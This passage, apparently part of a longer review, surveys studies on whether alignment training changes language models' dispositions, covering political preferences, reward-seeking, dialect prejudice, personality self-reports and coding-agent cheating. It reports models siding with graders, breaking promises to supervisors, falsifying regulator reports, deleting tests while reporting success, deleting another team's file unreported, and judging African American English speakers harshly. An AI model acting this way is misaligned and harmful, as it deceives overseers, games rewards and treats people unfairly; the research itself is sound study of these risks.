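Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences. They took eleven copies of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each further. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix brought every copy back to an even score. DPO on a balanced mix left the copies close to where they had started, and an extreme preference went away only when a clear majority of the new examples came from the other side. With DPO and then GRPO, four of the eleven Llama copies didn't reach an even score with any mix, and neither did eight of the eleven copies of OLMo 2 7B.

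Two models can also have the same preference but differ in how easily it is reversed. Liu and colleagues tested this on model copies that had learned Republican answers in a first stage of training and Democratic ones in a second. Telling these copies to ignore the question and give the Republican answer switched only 2% of their Democratic answers, but halving the change that the second stage had made to the weights switched 59% back. Among copies that had learned Republican answers in both stages, halving the second change switched almost none.

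The type of second-stage training also mattered. Halving the change it made brought back 38% of the old answers after supervised fine-tuning and 94% after DPO. DPO seems to have covered the old preference with a new one without removing much of it, which is about as close as these experiments come to showing a masked disposition. In tests that used only prompts, the new preference would have looked very firm. As with the misalignment that returned on cue, though, the old preference came from earlier fine-tuning, not from the base model.

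In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues used the opinionated models as teachers. A teacher answered 5,000 questions from an ordinary test, and a smaller base model then trained on those answers. The tests covered common-sense puzzles, general knowledge and grade-school math, with no questions about opinions. Students of a teacher that leaned toward one group still agreed with that group more than students of a teacher that leaned the other way did. This held for all three tests and all three student models, including on survey questions that even the teacher had never trained on.

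In two of the three tests, the teacher answered only with single numbers or letters, so the students can't have picked up the opinions from its writing style. But if one group's survey answers tend to come earlier in the list, a teacher might have learned to favour early options in general and passed that habit on. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the preference also carried over in the math test, where the teacher wrote out its solutions and had no list to choose from.

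### Siding with the grader

Liu and colleagues deliberately put their opinions into the training data. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference that nobody had intended, which they call reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work, and a reward-seeking model does whatever the grader rewards. It behaves identically to a model that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

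To separate the two, they changed what the model believed. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and the users prefer another. One copy of the model trained on these documents, and a second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how an AI behaves, so the model had no conduct to imitate. If R is how often a copy writes code in a given way, the measure is

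logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't),

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

Some of the choices were purely stylistic, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, which work the same way in Python. Even these choices measured whose wishes the model follows. A habit of using double quotation marks would largely cancel out, because both copies would have it.

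The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later checkpoints sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law more than earlier ones did. The measure changed much less over the run when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. If the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, one would expect a similar rise in those conflicts too.

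The increase was pronounced on short programming problems and weaker on longer ones and on tasks that included a moral dilemma. It also comes from one training run. The study compares early and late reinforcement learning, with no base model, so it concerns what later post-training did to an already trained model.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In this task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the job only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the job and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two.

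| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the job done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the same formula, the gap is 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The belief about the grader therefore roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in the run and multiplied them by about 68 late in it. The late checkpoint had broken promises at about the same high rate before it was given any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. They changed how it behaved when it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

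The model breaks its promise by calling a tool, which is clearly conduct. The pattern also appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify figures in a report to a regulator. The late checkpoint's honesty in these tasks depended heavily on which behavior it expected to earn a reward, so a test where it expected the grader to reward honesty would have made it look far more trustworthy than it was.

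The method could give wrong results, because training on millions of words of fake documents might change a model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues therefore tried it on models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right party, although the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four kinds of task. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for their code when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained them by reinforcement learning. On short problems, beliefs about the grader shifted one coding habit by 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and by 86 in the version that cheats. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points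 in the ordinary version and 15 in the version that cheats. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that Kimi K2.5 learned to seek reward more slowly.

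## Cases where manner and conduct come apart

Alignment training has changed how models bargain, which customs they respect and the outcome of a simulated user's coin flip, but it seems to have left at least one tendency from pre-training largely unchanged. Models judge people who write in African American English more harshly than people who write the same things in standard English, even when the models speak warmly of Black people. This is the best evidence for the register thesis at the level of dispositions.

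### Judging a writer by dialect

Sociolinguists have long used the matched-guise test, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and then describe the speakers. Because the message stays the same, any difference in the descriptions must come from the dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the test for language models. (Nature published the study that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).)

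They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probabilities of various next words. A word's association with the dialect is

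average of log [ p(word | dialect text) / p(word | standard text) ].

If "lazy" had a probability of 3% after the dialect version of a tweet and 2% after the standard version, that pair would contribute ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A negative score means the word is more strongly associated with standard English.

The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 linked the dialect most strongly to the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Psychologists have been collecting such adjectives from Americans since 1933, and the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans in those surveys.

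The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They associated it with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in dialect and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life 27.7% of the time when the text was in dialect and 22.8% of the time when it was in standard English. Each verdict is a single word, so the models' prose style can't explain the difference. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the cause was a bias against all dialects, or against any departure from standard English, and found that neither adequately explained the results.

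To study the effect of alignment training, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of each model's top adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's name | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| Only text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement for the named group was statistically significant, but the small change for the dialect was not. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to superficially hide their racism.

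GPT-3 already had this prejudice without any human feedback, whereas in the earlier examples of masked dispositions, the hidden disposition came from a previous round of fine-tuning. Changing only the prompt also brings out the prejudice in GPT-3.5.

Another possible explanation is that a model has two separate associations, one with the group's name and one with grammar like "I be so happy". RoBERTa and T5, which had no training with human feedback, also had much kinder associations with the name than with the dialect, and GPT-3 itself has a gap of 0.9 in the table. Human feedback could have changed the association with the name and missed the one with the grammar. If so, the kind words about Black people don't conceal a hostile attitude towards the name, because the training changed that attitude. Replacing "lazy" with "brilliant" also changes more than the model's manner.

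### Training the same base model

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Aligning to What?* by doing the training themselves. They started from Llama 3 8B and a small Mistral model, and tried three methods of preference training on Llama, mostly with Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then plotted each trait's association with the dialect against how favourable the trait is. The curve kept its general shape whichever method they used, while the curve for named racial groups moved more.

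With matched tweets, DPO on Llama raised the association scores by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Kind and unkind traits moved by nearly the same amount, so their order hardly changed. When the prompt named a racial group, the standard deviation was 0.232, so some traits moved much more than others.

The contrast is less clear than these figures suggest. With unrelated tweets in the two dialects, the standard deviation was 0.201, almost as large as for the named groups. When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, as it usually does in practice, neither kind of association changed much, so that version of the experiment doesn't show training making a model more polite while leaving its prejudice in place.

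The training was also light, with small adapters and at most three passes through the data. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, shows a larger change. Its curve for matched tweets is flatter, but it now associates nearly every trait, good or bad, more with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues see this as a new bias introduced while reducing the old one. Either way, heavy post-training can change the associations with the dialect.

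### Dialect prejudice in newer models

The prejudice is still easy to find in 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated. Informal spelling might partly explain the low ratings for professional tone, so the judgements about the writers' abilities are better evidence of prejudice. All 19 models rated the writers as less hireable (14 significantly so), and 16 rated them as less intelligent (11 significantly so). The pattern was less uniform when a name, rather than dialect, signalled the writer's race.

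Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten models for judgements relevant to housing. All ten linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard English. Pidgin fared worst overall. The models also linked each dialect to a different set of stereotypes, so they weren't just reacting to non-standard English in general.

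How a model is asked also affects how much bias it shows. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as politeness and intelligence. When DeepSeek-V3 saw both versions of a tweet together, the differences between its ratings (measured by Cohen's d) were on average about 52% larger than when it rated each version alone. Employers who use a model to rank applicants would be asking it to make this kind of comparison.

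Telling DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model which dialect each tweet was in made their side-by-side ratings even more biased. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found less prejudice when race was explicit. But labelling a tweet's dialect differs from asking a question about Black people, and training may have improved the models' answers to the familiar question without affecting how they respond to the label.

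None of these 2026 studies compares the models with their base versions. They show that today's assistants have the prejudice, but not whether post-training reduced it, worsened it or left it unchanged.

### A tendency that nobody trained against

Even if the prejudice survived training intact, it is only one disposition, and developers had apparently not tried to change it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers filtered overt racism out of training data and used human feedback against it, but had no measures against covert racism. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Kalluri suggests that developers had either ignored the problem or not known about it. Raters can't mark down a prejudice that doesn't appear in the replies they read, so its survival would be weak evidence about tendencies they do see, such as a willingness to help with a poisoning.

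But training often changes things that nobody targeted. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code led GPT-4o to praise Nazi ideology. If ordinary post-training selects a fair and kind character, as the persona selection model might suggest, we would expect that character to be fair to dialect speakers too. It isn't, which somewhat supports the register thesis.

Human behaviour suggests a possible explanation. According to Hofmann and colleagues, most white Americans now report positive attitudes towards African Americans in surveys, yet help to maintain racial inequality through choices such as where to live. They also cite research in which callers whose voices sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get appointments to view housing in mostly white areas. Pre-training text must include the work of many writers who are courteous, professional and sincerely opposed to racism, but who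 still think less of someone who writes "I be so happy". If post-training selects the character of a courteous professional, that character may include the same prejudice.

Suppose a landlord is polite to every caller but calls back only those who sound white. The landlord's upbringing taught politeness but not fairness. It may also have taught the landlord to keep promises and return deposits, and the only way to find out is to check each of these separately. Similarly, one disposition surviving alignment training doesn't show that dispositions generally survive it. Showing that would require a broad sample of dispositions, including ones that developers trained against. Several dispositions, such as the readiness to refuse harmful requests, clearly changed.

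Post-training could even strengthen an unnoticed prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to text in mainstream English than to text in African American English. Training on these scores would push a model away from the dialect, but it might change the model's writing more than its judgments of people.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the prejudice by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give the dialect version of each tweet the scores it had given the standard version. The gap between the scores shrank on about half of the traits but grew on others, and the results were also mixed when the model compared tweets side by side. The experiment was small, and a developer with more data might do better, but it makes it less likely that the prejudice persists only because nobody has tried to remove it.

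### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

A model's description of its own personality can also differ from what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave two standard questionnaires to six small base models and their instruction-tuned versions. One measures the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation, roughly the ability to control oneself and pursue goals.

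The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. When the researchers repeated the questions, the tuned models' answers also varied less, by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. The correlations between traits were closer to those found in people. For example, the link between conscientiousness and self-regulation was stronger.

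Han and colleagues then used tasks from psychology to test whether 12 tuned models behaved as they described themselves. These were the six small models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- To measure risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards bring rewards and bad cards bring penalties.
- To measure stereotyping, it pairs words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.
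- For honesty, it answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states it again on review. The researchers compare its confidence with its accuracy and the two statements with each other.
- For sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that psychologists find in people, when chance would give 50%. Qwen3 235B did better, at 82%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

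Prompts also had an uneven effect. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. Prompts for self-regulation did not reliably change risk-taking. In a clearer case, Sun and Zhang's forgiveness direction made a model sound more forgiving while its choices became less forgiving.

The experiments by Han and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that current alignment techniques "shape outputs rather than dispositions", because the base models only answered the questionnaires and never did the tasks. Training may have changed the models' risk-taking or sycophancy a great deal without making their self-descriptions more accurate.

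The method may also make the links look weaker than they are. Psychologists usually compare different people, but Han and colleagues calculated each model's percentages from repeated runs of that model under varying prompts and settings. This is like asking whether one person takes more risks on days when they report being more outgoing. If training makes a model's self-descriptions very stable, they vary too little to predict much. The experiment with personality prompts avoids this problem because the prompts changed the self-descriptions a lot, which makes it the stronger part of the study.

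Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, by contrast, estimated tendencies from models' choices, and these estimates did predict behaviour on new tasks. A model may therefore have fairly consistent dispositions that its questionnaire answers don't reveal. Han and colleagues left out reasoning models, so their results may not hold for them.

### Similar manners, different cheating rates

When an assistant works as an agent, its tone and conduct can conflict within a single message. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study, describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. When it couldn't convert one test, it deleted the test and mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning. But its report to the user began with "Perfect!" and put a green check mark next to "Integration Tests Converted". About 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions contained severe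 cases of misrepresenting success.

Some assistants cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the cheating test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

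| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Gray Swan measured cheating rather than tone, but all of these models are assistants, and Nieth and colleagues found that chat models from different developers share many habits of style. A user could hardly tell from a model's polite, well-organized prose whether it cheats often or rarely. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide either, since the cheating rates of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

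The table doesn't show whether training changed the conduct of any one model, because it contains no base models. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, or its training may have failed to remove a tendency it already had. The models also differ in their pre-training data, size and capabilities. Comparing Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 removes some of these differences, but a new version can have a new base model. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is also wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

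Other tests found a much narrower range of cheating rates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. CyberScoop reports that when users challenged the models about cheating, fewer than half of the replies called it wrong. More capable models did not cheat more, and the researchers suspect that the differences come from training and alignment techniques. If they are right, post-training affects conduct here, but confirming this would require running the same test on one model at several stages of training.

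A cheating rate also depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, without access to teammates' work, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that cheats in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs might therefore cheat far more often when it works alongside agents whose cheating has been accepted.
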